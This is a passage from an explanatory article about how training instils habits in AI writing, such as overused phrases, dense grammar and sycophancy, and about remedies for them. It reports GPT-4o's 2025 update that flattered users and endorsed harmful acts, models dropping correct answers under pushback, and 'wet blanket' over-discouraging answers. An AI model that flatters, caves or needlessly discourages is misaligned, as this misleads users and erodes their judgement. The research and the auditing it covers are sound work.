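If the preference is real, it could come from the judges' age or variety of English, or from the task itself. Someone who skims two abstracts on an unfamiliar subject may take certain words as a sign of quality. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same pairs to specialists and non-specialists from several countries, with and without time pressure.

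### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

A person who picks one kind of text 52.4% of the time is close to indifferent. A model trained on many such choices can still develop a strong habit, because the random variation in the choices averages out and the slight preference remains.

A reward model gives each answer a score $r$. Developers usually train it so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a judge will choose:

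$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A 52.4% preference corresponds to a difference of $\ln(0.524/0.476)\approx 0.096$. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

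$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The odds of an answer with the favoured words, relative to an otherwise equal answer without them, therefore grow by a factor of $e^{0.096/\beta}$. For the same judges' preference, this factor is 2.6 when $\beta=0.1$ and 122 when $\beta=0.02$. In the second case, wording that began in one of every 1,000 answers ends up in about 109 of every 1,000. With no penalty, the ideal model would always choose the higher-scoring wording, however small the difference.

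Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, observed something close to this in an experiment with a preference for short answers. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Every event could be described with a longer or a shorter wording, for instance with or without an optional "that", and both counted as correct. They then subtracted a length penalty from the reward.

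Without the penalty for drifting, every run with a length penalty, even the weakest, ended up using the shorter wording almost every time. With it, the preference for short wording grew gradually as the length penalty increased. People, by contrast, use both forms, depending on context.

Some of the runs with neither penalty ended up always using the short form and others never did, depending only on the random starting conditions. Reinforcement learning can therefore instil a habit even when the reward neither favours nor penalises it. If that also happens in large models, developers could search every reward signal, as OpenAI did for goblins, and find none that favoured the habit.

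### Biases in reward models

The calculation above assumes that the reward model learns the judges' preferences accurately, but the model may exaggerate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features that might raise a score without improving the answer: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

To isolate a feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to contain more of it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. For each feature, they collected judgements from three people on each of 100 such pairs, and had four open reward models score the same pairs.

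The reward models gave the higher score to answers with lists 89.5% of the time and to padded answers 60.1% of the time. On average across the five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. People also liked lists, and the models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of those pairs.

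All four reward models had learned from the same collection of preference data, so the researchers examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons from it. When only one of two answers contained jargon, judges chose that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. A judge may have chosen an answer with jargon because an expert wrote it and it was correct, but the data record only the choice, so a reward model can learn to give higher scores for the jargon itself.

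The controlled pairs suggest that this happened. Across the five features, the average correlation was slightly negative with human choices (−0.12) and clearly positive with the reward models' choices (+0.36). The people in this test lived in the United States and Britain and may have had different tastes from those who produced the training data, which could explain part of the gap.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took comparisons in which neither answer had an unwanted feature, such as jargon, and rewrote the losing answer to include it. This gave them examples in which an answer with the feature lost to one without it. They then trained the reward models again on a mix of these examples and ordinary ones.

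Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The researchers attribute both increases to overcorrection, since the original models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and had favoured agreement less often than people did. Applying this method to a feature that people sometimes want could therefore make the scores worse. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The researchers did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, so the study doesn't show how much less jargon such a model would write.

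### Counting "not X but Y"

A word list can find "delve", but it is no use against "not X but Y" because "not", "but" and "it" are too common. *Artificial Epanorthosis* counts the pattern with rules that match three forms: "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y", and the version split across two sentences, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey." It then divides the rate of matches per 10,000 words in model text by the rate in human text of the same genre, so a ratio above 1 indicates overuse.

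The models were three sizes of Claude, writing in English from prompts that never mentioned the pattern.

| Genre | People | Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

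Only the results for speeches and informal answers were statistically significant, and neither would remain so after correcting for testing seven genres. Many of the human speeches and essays were also from the nineteenth or early twentieth century, when prose style was different.

The detector's errors may matter more. When the author and a second annotator checked an Italian version by hand, 82% of its matches in model text were real cases of the pattern, compared with only 17% in human text, where people mostly use the same words for ordinary contrasts. The two annotators also often disagreed about what counted as the pattern.

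Nobody has checked whether the English detector makes errors at the same rates. If it does, counting only real cases would multiply each ratio by about 4.8 (0.82 ÷ 0.17). Claude's overuse in speeches would rise from about twofold to nearly elevenfold, and the ratio for informal answers from 0.16 to about 0.8. The apparent underuse in informal answers may therefore come mostly from false matches in the human text.

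### The rise of "rather than"

Zamaraeva and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by studying one related phrase, "rather than", which a program can find reliably. They compared 4,744 papers on language processing from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. The rate of "rather than" rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 per 1,000 words. "Instead of" and "as opposed to" became less common, but their combined decline was less than a tenth as large as the rise, so authors weren't simply swapping one phrase for another.

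The researchers also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Given the 2019 abstracts, GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words, slightly less than the real papers did. The much newer GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times, and Claude Opus 5.5, tested on a subset of these abstracts, used it 0.75 times.

Two of the researchers, who review papers regularly, labelled each use as annoying or legitimate without knowing its source. One found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying and the other 8.3%. Because a 2026 paper contains eight uses on average, about half of the papers contain at least one that annoys a given reader. In the random samples from 2026, 116 uses annoyed at least one of the two researchers, but only 13 annoyed both. A developer who wanted to remove only the annoying uses would therefore have trouble collecting consistent examples.

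To look for the cause, the researchers examined four public preference datasets, two judged by humans and two by AI, and found that the judges favoured answers with the construction. They also took sentences from real papers and either removed the clause beginning with "rather than" or replaced it with a clause of the same length that contained no contrast. Open reward models gave the original sentences higher scores.

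Models used the "not X but Y" construction more when instructed to be honest. This result comes from a dataset of 256,000 answers, each written under a randomly assigned instruction, such as to be helpful or to be honest, so the difference can be attributed to the instruction. Honest writers often state the limits of a claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Both annotators found such disclaimers annoying more often than other uses of the construction, though for one of them the difference was not significant in every sample.

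The researchers conjecture that a judge comparing single answers rewards a careful disclaimer but can't detect how tiresome such phrases become across a whole text. The same problem may have encouraged the use of "load-bearing" in Claude's writing.

However, when the researchers tested the open model Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning, its use of "rather than" did not rise from stage to stage, although its preference data were among the four datasets they examined. Each version used the phrase only 21 to 26 times in all its first drafts, so the test could easily have missed a modest rise. But if preference data of this kind were enough to produce the rates seen in GPT-6-sol, the rise should have been obvious. The commercial models' preference data may favour the phrase more strongly, or their training may amplify the same slight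 preference more.

### Sentences that are hard to read

Other habits have no fixed wording. Besides training their small model, Clark and colleagues studied nine recent commercial and open models for constructions that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. These include nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it"), stacks of three or more nouns, clauses that leave out "that", and verbs for living things applied to objects, as when a function "swallows" an error. All nine models applied such verbs to objects more often than people did in comparable text, and they also used rare word pairs more often.

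To test whether the subject matter had forced these choices, the researchers machine-translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the difficult constructions became less common, so simpler wording had been available. Translation software tends to produce common phrasing whatever the input, which could have caused some of the drop. But text from Meta's older Llama models changed little, which suggests that the newer models' style caused most of the drop.

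Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the difference exceeded the statistical uncertainty. This gives some independent support to Anthropic's statement that its 5.5 models write more clearly, although the study measured constructions, not how well people understood the text.

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and programming is the cause, because it rewards correct results and may favour using fewer tokens, whether or not a person can follow the text. Results from the small model support part of this idea. After training with a length penalty, the model also dropped "that" from two constructions that this training had not covered. Of four less similar constructions, the preference for shorter wording carried over to only one, and only without the penalty for drifting. The experiment shows that pressure to be brief can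 change a model's grammar, but not that this pressure produced the dense style of the large models.

### Instructions, rewriting and retraining

*Artificial Epanorthosis* also tested remedies for "not X but Y" in Italian, where the models used it even more. The figures are uses per 10,000 words.

| Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
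| One-line instruction, promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Choosing the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the finished text | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Adapter trained on preference pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Adapter trained on plain examples | 75.4 | 1.7 |

When instructed to write affirmatively and avoid the "not X but Y" pattern, the two larger Claude models stopped using it completely, and the smallest used it about half as often. In promotional texts, the reduction could have been due to chance.

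An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer attaches to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The first adapter was trained on 570 pairs of plain and emphatic versions of the same content, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The adapter learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but the model then used the pattern slightly more in new texts. The second adapter was trained to imitate 797 plain versions and almost eliminated the pattern.

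The second adapter took the model well below the human rate in Italian, which was about 12 per 10,000 words in argument and 14 in speeches. But a developer can turn an adapter down. If $W$ is a block of the model's original weights and $\Delta W$ the adapter's change to it, the model runs with

$$W'=W+\alpha\,\Delta W$$

where $\alpha$ is 0 with the adapter off and 1 at full strength. At $\alpha=0.75$, argumentative essays had 12.3 uses per 10,000 words, almost exactly the human rate. But at $\alpha=0.25$, the rate in promotional texts rose from 68.5 to 96.0 before falling at higher settings. Each genre had only two prompts, so some of these movements may be noise. The author also did not measure whether the adapter changed the meaning of the texts, although a model trained to avoid corrections might leave out a necessary one.

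### Going back to the start of a phrase

Paech and colleagues handle phrases and sentence patterns with the same software, the Antislop sampler, which returns to the start of a banned phrase and draws again. It keeps a record of the tokens it has drawn and of the alternatives at each step, and it checks the text against its list after each new token. When it finds a match, it lowers the probability of the token that began the match:

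$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The developer sets the strength $s$ between 0 and 1. At $s=1$, the probability falls by a factor of ten billion, which amounts to a complete ban. The software then discards every candidate whose probability is below a set fraction of the highest remaining probability, and draws again from the rest.

Milder settings allow a banned word when no alternative is likely enough. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" is on the list, and $s$ is 0.2. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", only 0.0005. The penalty reduces "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely, and the software excludes candidates less than a tenth as likely as the top one, so it draws "Tapestry" again. It then ignores this match to avoid backtracking forever.

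At $s=0.4$, the sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories but still let the model use one when the prompt required it. At full strength it removed all of them, even with 8,000 patterns on the list, and an AI judge rated the writing slightly better than before. Blocking the first token of each pattern on the same list instead reduced the quality score from about 68 to 28 out of 100. In one small model's output, the sampler also removed every "not X, but Y" that its rules could detect.

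The method's main drawback is that it slows text generation. The software produced 69% less text per second with a list of 1,000 patterns, and 96% less with 8,000. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, since few developers would need such long lists. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many users of commercial models don't have.

### Training on a single token

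To avoid the loss of speed, Paech and colleagues used the sampler's corrections as training data. Each time the sampler goes back, it produces an example with three parts: the text so far, the token that began the banned phrase, and several acceptable alternatives. If a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model continues with "Elara", the alternatives might include "Nadia" and "Freya".

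They call their training method final token preference optimisation, or FTPO. For each alternative $c$, it looks at the gap $\Delta_c$ between that token's raw score and the raw score of the rejected token. The training pushes the gap up with a weight of

$$w_c=\min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

so the push weakens as the gap approaches a chosen margin $m$ and stops when it gets there. Two further terms limit the side effects. One lets the scores of the rejected token and its alternatives move a little freely, then penalises larger changes. The other penalises any change in the scores of all other tokens.

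DPO can use the same examples, but it raises the probability of only one alternative at a time and doesn't stop at a set margin. The results for Google's Gemma 3 12B show the difference. AI models gave the two quality scores, and the diversity figure compares the trained model's range of vocabulary with the original model's.

| Patterns banned | Training | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity |
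|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| 2,000 | FTPO | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| 2,000 | DPO | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| 8,000 | FTPO | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| 8,000 | DPO | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

The stopping rule seems to be essential. When the researchers effectively switched it off, the model avoided 98% of the banned phrases, but its quality score fell to about 20 and it began repeating single words. DPO also did less damage when they restrained it more strongly, but it then removed only about 75% of the phrases.

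When FTPO targeted 2,000 patterns, Gemma's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 59.0% to 55.9%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so the researchers trained only its final layer, which removed 66% of the phrases. They did not ask human readers to rate any of the writing.

### New habits in place of banned ones

Removing one overused phrase can lead a model to overuse another. To catch this, Paech and colleagues' software has the model write new stories after the first round of bans and searches them for newly overused phrases. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured this effect for characters' names in 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages.

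Their measure is the probability that two characters picked at random from a collection share a name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this is

$$SR=\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the others all have different names, the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name is 3.8%. If a ban turns every Elara into Mira, that chance is still 3.8%, even though a count of banned names would fall to zero. The researchers therefore split this measure into repetition of names the model already overused and repetition of new ones. When they gave the models fixed lists of banned names, repetition moved to new names, and the share of names used by real people fell by more than half.

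A fixed list fails partly because the model writes each story separately and has no record of the names in the others. The researchers' own method keeps that record outside the model. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then suggests five sets of names and states a probability for each. Software scores every name by how common it was in the model's earlier stories or in the current batch, whichever is higher. It then picks set $i$ with a probability proportional to

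$$\hat p_i\,e^{-\lambda s_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the model's stated probability, $s_i$ is the total score of the names in the set, and $\lambda$ determines how strongly the software avoids repetition. The chosen names go into the story and into the record.

This reduced the average chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Asking for several sets and sampling among them reduced repetition by 89% on its own, and adding the record raised the reduction to 95%. The method needs no access to the model's weights or token probabilities, but it takes one more request per story than filling in the placeholders directly. It also relies on the fact that software can replace names throughout a story without changing the rest of the text, whereas replacing "not X but Y" would require rewriting the sentence.

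## Excessive agreement in GPT-4o

Excessive agreement is more likely than an overused phrase to affect what users do, because people ask chatbots whether they are in the right. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It flattered users, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes an exchange reported by Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder.

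OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, described the training and the release tests in more detail.

### What changed in training

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them.

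OpenAI gives each of its reward signals a weight. In simplified form, an answer $y$ receives the total reward

$$R(y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(y)$$

where $r_k(y)$ is its score on signal $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Each change had looked beneficial individually. To see how that is possible, suppose the primary signal puts a frank answer 10 points ahead of a flattering one. One change moves the balance 6 points towards flattery and another moves it 5. With either change alone, the frank answer still wins. With both, the flattering answer wins by a point, and reinforcement learning makes it more common. (These numbers are invented.)

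OpenAI called its explanation for the sycophancy an early assessment. Neither post gives the weights of the reward signals or reports the result of repeating the training without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much those ratings contributed. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

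### Why the release tests missed it

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations. None of the evaluations used for releases tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not made their work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause, whereas a sycophantic model can harm a user who means well.

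In OpenAI's small user comparison, people seemed to like the new version of GPT-4o, but this was weak evidence that the model had improved. The comparison relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so it could be expected to do well on a test that counts them, whether its answers had become more helpful or only more flattering.

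OpenAI needed to test something other than users' approval, such as how often the model endorsed a claim it should have corrected. Including more users would only have reduced the random error in measuring approval.

The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

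### The withdrawal and the new checks

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to limit the harm quickly. OpenAI has not said how well this worked. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new problems. The previous version was more balanced but may also have been sycophantic, since staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

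OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality problems, as reasons to stop a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user comparison looked good. That promise addresses the mistake made in April more directly than the new tests do. Testers might also have noticed the goblins, which a sycophancy test would not have detected.

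Two other changes OpenAI promised could again favor flattering models. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release and comment on them, but volunteers may like flattery as much as other users do. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but a flattering model may still score well if OpenAI measures satisfaction by whether people come back.

In the first post, OpenAI also promised users a choice of several default personalities. One that ChatGPT later offered was Nerdy, the personality in which most of the goblins appeared.

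### Why approval favours agreement

Researchers had identified the likely cause eighteen months earlier. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user said they liked it and less if the user said they disliked it.

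To find out whether people's preferences encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model that predicts people's choices from these comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\!\left(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\right)$$

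Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ does, and 0 if they are equal. The number $\alpha_i$ measures how much people care about the feature, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters did.

Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answers people preferred. People also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but training can turn a preference of that size into a strong habit, as the calculations for "delve" showed. Thumbs ratings may be even more vulnerable, because the person rating the answer is the one it agreed with.

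However, pursuing approval increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others when Sharma and colleagues selected answers that scored higher and higher with the reward model for Claude 2. They also scored the answers as if the user had explicitly asked for the truth, which led to more truthful selections. The reward model could apparently identify truthful answers but did not give truth enough weight by default.

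Human raters are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of these models gave up answers they were confident in as often as ones they were unsure of. This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. The example answers used for fine-tuning may have been sycophantic, especially if an earlier model wrote them.

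### What agreement does to users

Many people ask chatbots about their relationships and their own conduct, so factual questions show only part of the problem. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the model has flattered the user by disagreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) therefore measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

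The researchers used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts. They chose only Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In one example from Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the poster had left trash in a park with no trash cans. A popular human reply, quoted in Fortune (2026), explained that the park expected visitors to take their trash home. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

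Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to Stanford Report (2026), this figure covers the advice questions and the Reddit posts. It must be a difference in percentage points, at least for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. For the advice questions, people endorsed 39% of actions and the models' figure was 48 higher. If this is also in percentage points, the models endorsed about 87%.

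These rates leave out answers that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 answers about harmful acts either endorsed or rejected the act. If the model endorsed the act in 47% of those, it did so in about one in ten answers overall. That is much lower than 47%, but still a lot for acts such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The researchers then tested the effects on 2,405 people in three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical model for eight turns. The table shows the difference sycophancy made on a scale from 1 to 7.

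| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, adviser presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

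The experiments had no neutral condition, so they show the difference between the effects of agreement and criticism, not the effect of agreement alone. Critical answers may account for some of the difference by making participants doubt themselves. The researchers had considered using neutral answers, but readers often took them as agreement. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have deserved support. The experiments also measured only immediate effects on judgement, and all the participants lived in the United States.

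These effects did not differ significantly when the adviser appeared to be a person rather than an AI, although participants trusted the supposed person more. Labeling advice as machine-written is therefore unlikely to protect users.

People also preferred the answers that misled them. They rated sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it. Fortune (2026) reports that participants found sycophantic and critical answers about equally objective. These findings help explain why OpenAI's user comparison was misleading, because sycophantic answers do well on both quality ratings and return visits, and users may not notice anything to complain about.

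### Warmth and accuracy

OpenAI intended the April update to improve ChatGPT's default personality, and the testers who worried about it talked about tone and style. Developers often adjust style separately, assuming that a friendlier model will still give the same information. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested that assumption with GPT-4o and four open models.

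The researchers collected 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and every fact. They fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten answers, then tested the original and warm models on questions with known answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

Warm models made more errors in all four subjects. In an example from a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), most models asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack explain that it's a myth, but a warm model may call coughing "an interesting response". The next table shows the average increase in errors by what the user's message contained.

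| User's message | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report that error rates increased by 10 to 30 percentage points. The average increase for plain questions was lower, at 7.4 points, so the top of that range must describe particular models and conditions. An increase of 7.4 points is still large, because the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the subjects. On average, the error rate rose by about 60% relative to the original.

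Standard benchmarks showed almost no sign of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad test of knowledge and a test of school mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Only the smallest model, Llama 8B, was an exception, losing 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who looked only at these scores would have concluded that only the tone of the other four models had changed.

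To check whether fine-tuning itself had damaged the models, the researchers trained three of them on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' shorter answers didn't explain the errors either, because warmth still added 7.0 points to the error rate after the researchers controlled for length. Instructing the original models to be warm, without fine-tuning, also tended to increase errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

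GPT-4o may have softened some corrections when rewriting the answers, despite its instructions, in which case the models learned from examples whose content had also changed. The researchers compared 50 rewritten answers with the originals, but if 2% of all the rewrites, about 73 answers, had lost a correction, a random sample of 50 would have missed all of them 36% of the time. The check therefore can't rule out a few dozen altered answers, though these seem unlikely to account for the whole effect. Commercial developers also use more elaborate training, which could make the effect smaller or larger.

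Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the link between warmth and agreement from people, who often soften the truth to be kind. A model that learns to produce comforting language may also learn the agreement that usually comes with it. Raters who reward warmth over correctness could strengthen the link.

An answer can be warm without agreeing with the user. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues included warm answers that criticised the user and neutral ones that agreed. Participants' views of their own behaviour depended on whether the answer agreed with them, not on its tone. Making a sycophantic model sound more formal would therefore do little to protect its users. The tone of a single text can be changed without changing its content, but training a model on one may also change the other, so a developer who changes a model's tone needs to test its accuracy again. The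 test should include questions from users who are sad or mistaken, since those produced the most errors.

### What an audit score measures

Some developers now publish sycophancy scores. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. As Wu and colleagues report, each figure comes from about 4,000 automated investigations, in which Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition.

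In each investigation, one model plays the user in an invented scenario and a second model scores the behaviour of the model under test. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, explains that the investigating model can write the system prompt, invent the results of tool calls and restart a conversation to try another approach. It can therefore look for weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss. But because it looks for problems, its conversations aren't a random sample of what users experience, and 1.60 can't be converted into a percentage of ordinary chats.

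The score also combines how often a model is sycophantic with how badly. Suppose a share $f$ of the investigations receives a score of $s$ and all the others receive 1. The average is then

$$\bar S = 1+f(s-1)$$

Opus 5.5 would average 1.60 if 60% of its investigations scored 2 and the rest scored 1, or if 6.7% scored 10 and the rest scored 1. In the first case, the model would often be slightly too polite. In the second, it would usually behave well but occasionally encourage someone's delusion. A developer would need to see the whole distribution to tell the two cases apart.

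The drop of 0.17 between the two models is small on a ten-point scale, but it removes 22% of Opus 5's distance from the best possible score. With 4,000 investigations per model, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance unless individual scores vary greatly or many investigations share the same few scenarios. If the drop is real, Opus 5.5 is less sycophantic by the judging model's standards. The scores don't measure whether users would notice the difference or make better decisions. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and criticised the field for not studying how people perceive it.

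A single score may also combine different faults. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) examined three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A program given only the text identified the right kind 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated all three perfectly from its fourteenth layer onward. If these kinds have different mechanisms, training could improve the average score by reducing one kind while leaving another unchanged.

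Anthropic's score may not capture well how readily a model gives in to a user's objections, since its definition covers only unprompted agreement. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's expert testers found Opus 4.7 prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", although its audit score was close to those of earlier models. As with GPT-4o, people who talked to the model noticed something that the measurements did not show, but this time Anthropic published the testers' finding alongside the score.

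A low sycophancy score isn't always good, because a model can get one by discouraging everyone. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. Testing a model on good plans as well as bad ones would show whether it can tell them apart or just objects to both.

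## Swearing and repeated tool calls in AI agents

Testers can miss an AI agent's habits because an agent working through a long task writes a lot of text that hardly anyone reads.

### The layers of an agent's output

An agent works in steps. At each step the model may reason, write a short message and make one or more tool calls. Software runs the calls, and the model reads the results at the next step. When it finishes, it writes a final answer for the user.

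Programmers receive a model's reasoning, answer and tool calls in separate fields. In an example from *deep thinking*, a guide to the Chinese company Xiaomi's models, the reasoning field starts with "Hmm" and some thoughts about what the user wants. The answer field contains only a tidy description of machine learning, and the tool-call field is empty.

A quirk in one layer of an agent's output may not show up in another. A filter that checks only final answers will miss a word that appears only in the reasoning, and neither the filter nor a reader can tell from the answer that the agent ran the same search twice. Fixes can also apply to a single layer, as with Claude Code's limit on text between tool calls.

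Swearing can occur in any part of a model's output that contains prose. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes it in ordinary answers in August 2026. ChatGPT used the f-word about a cartoon character after the user had said only things like "God damn." In agents, swearing appeared mainly in the reasoning.

### Searching 200,000 runs for swear words

Vals AI, a firm that tests models, first noticed the swearing in a model from the company Thinking Machines. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model wrote "fuck" in 50 of 2,655 runs, where a run is one attempt at one task. A week later, Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026) extended the search to 102 models and 200,353 runs on 21 benchmarks.

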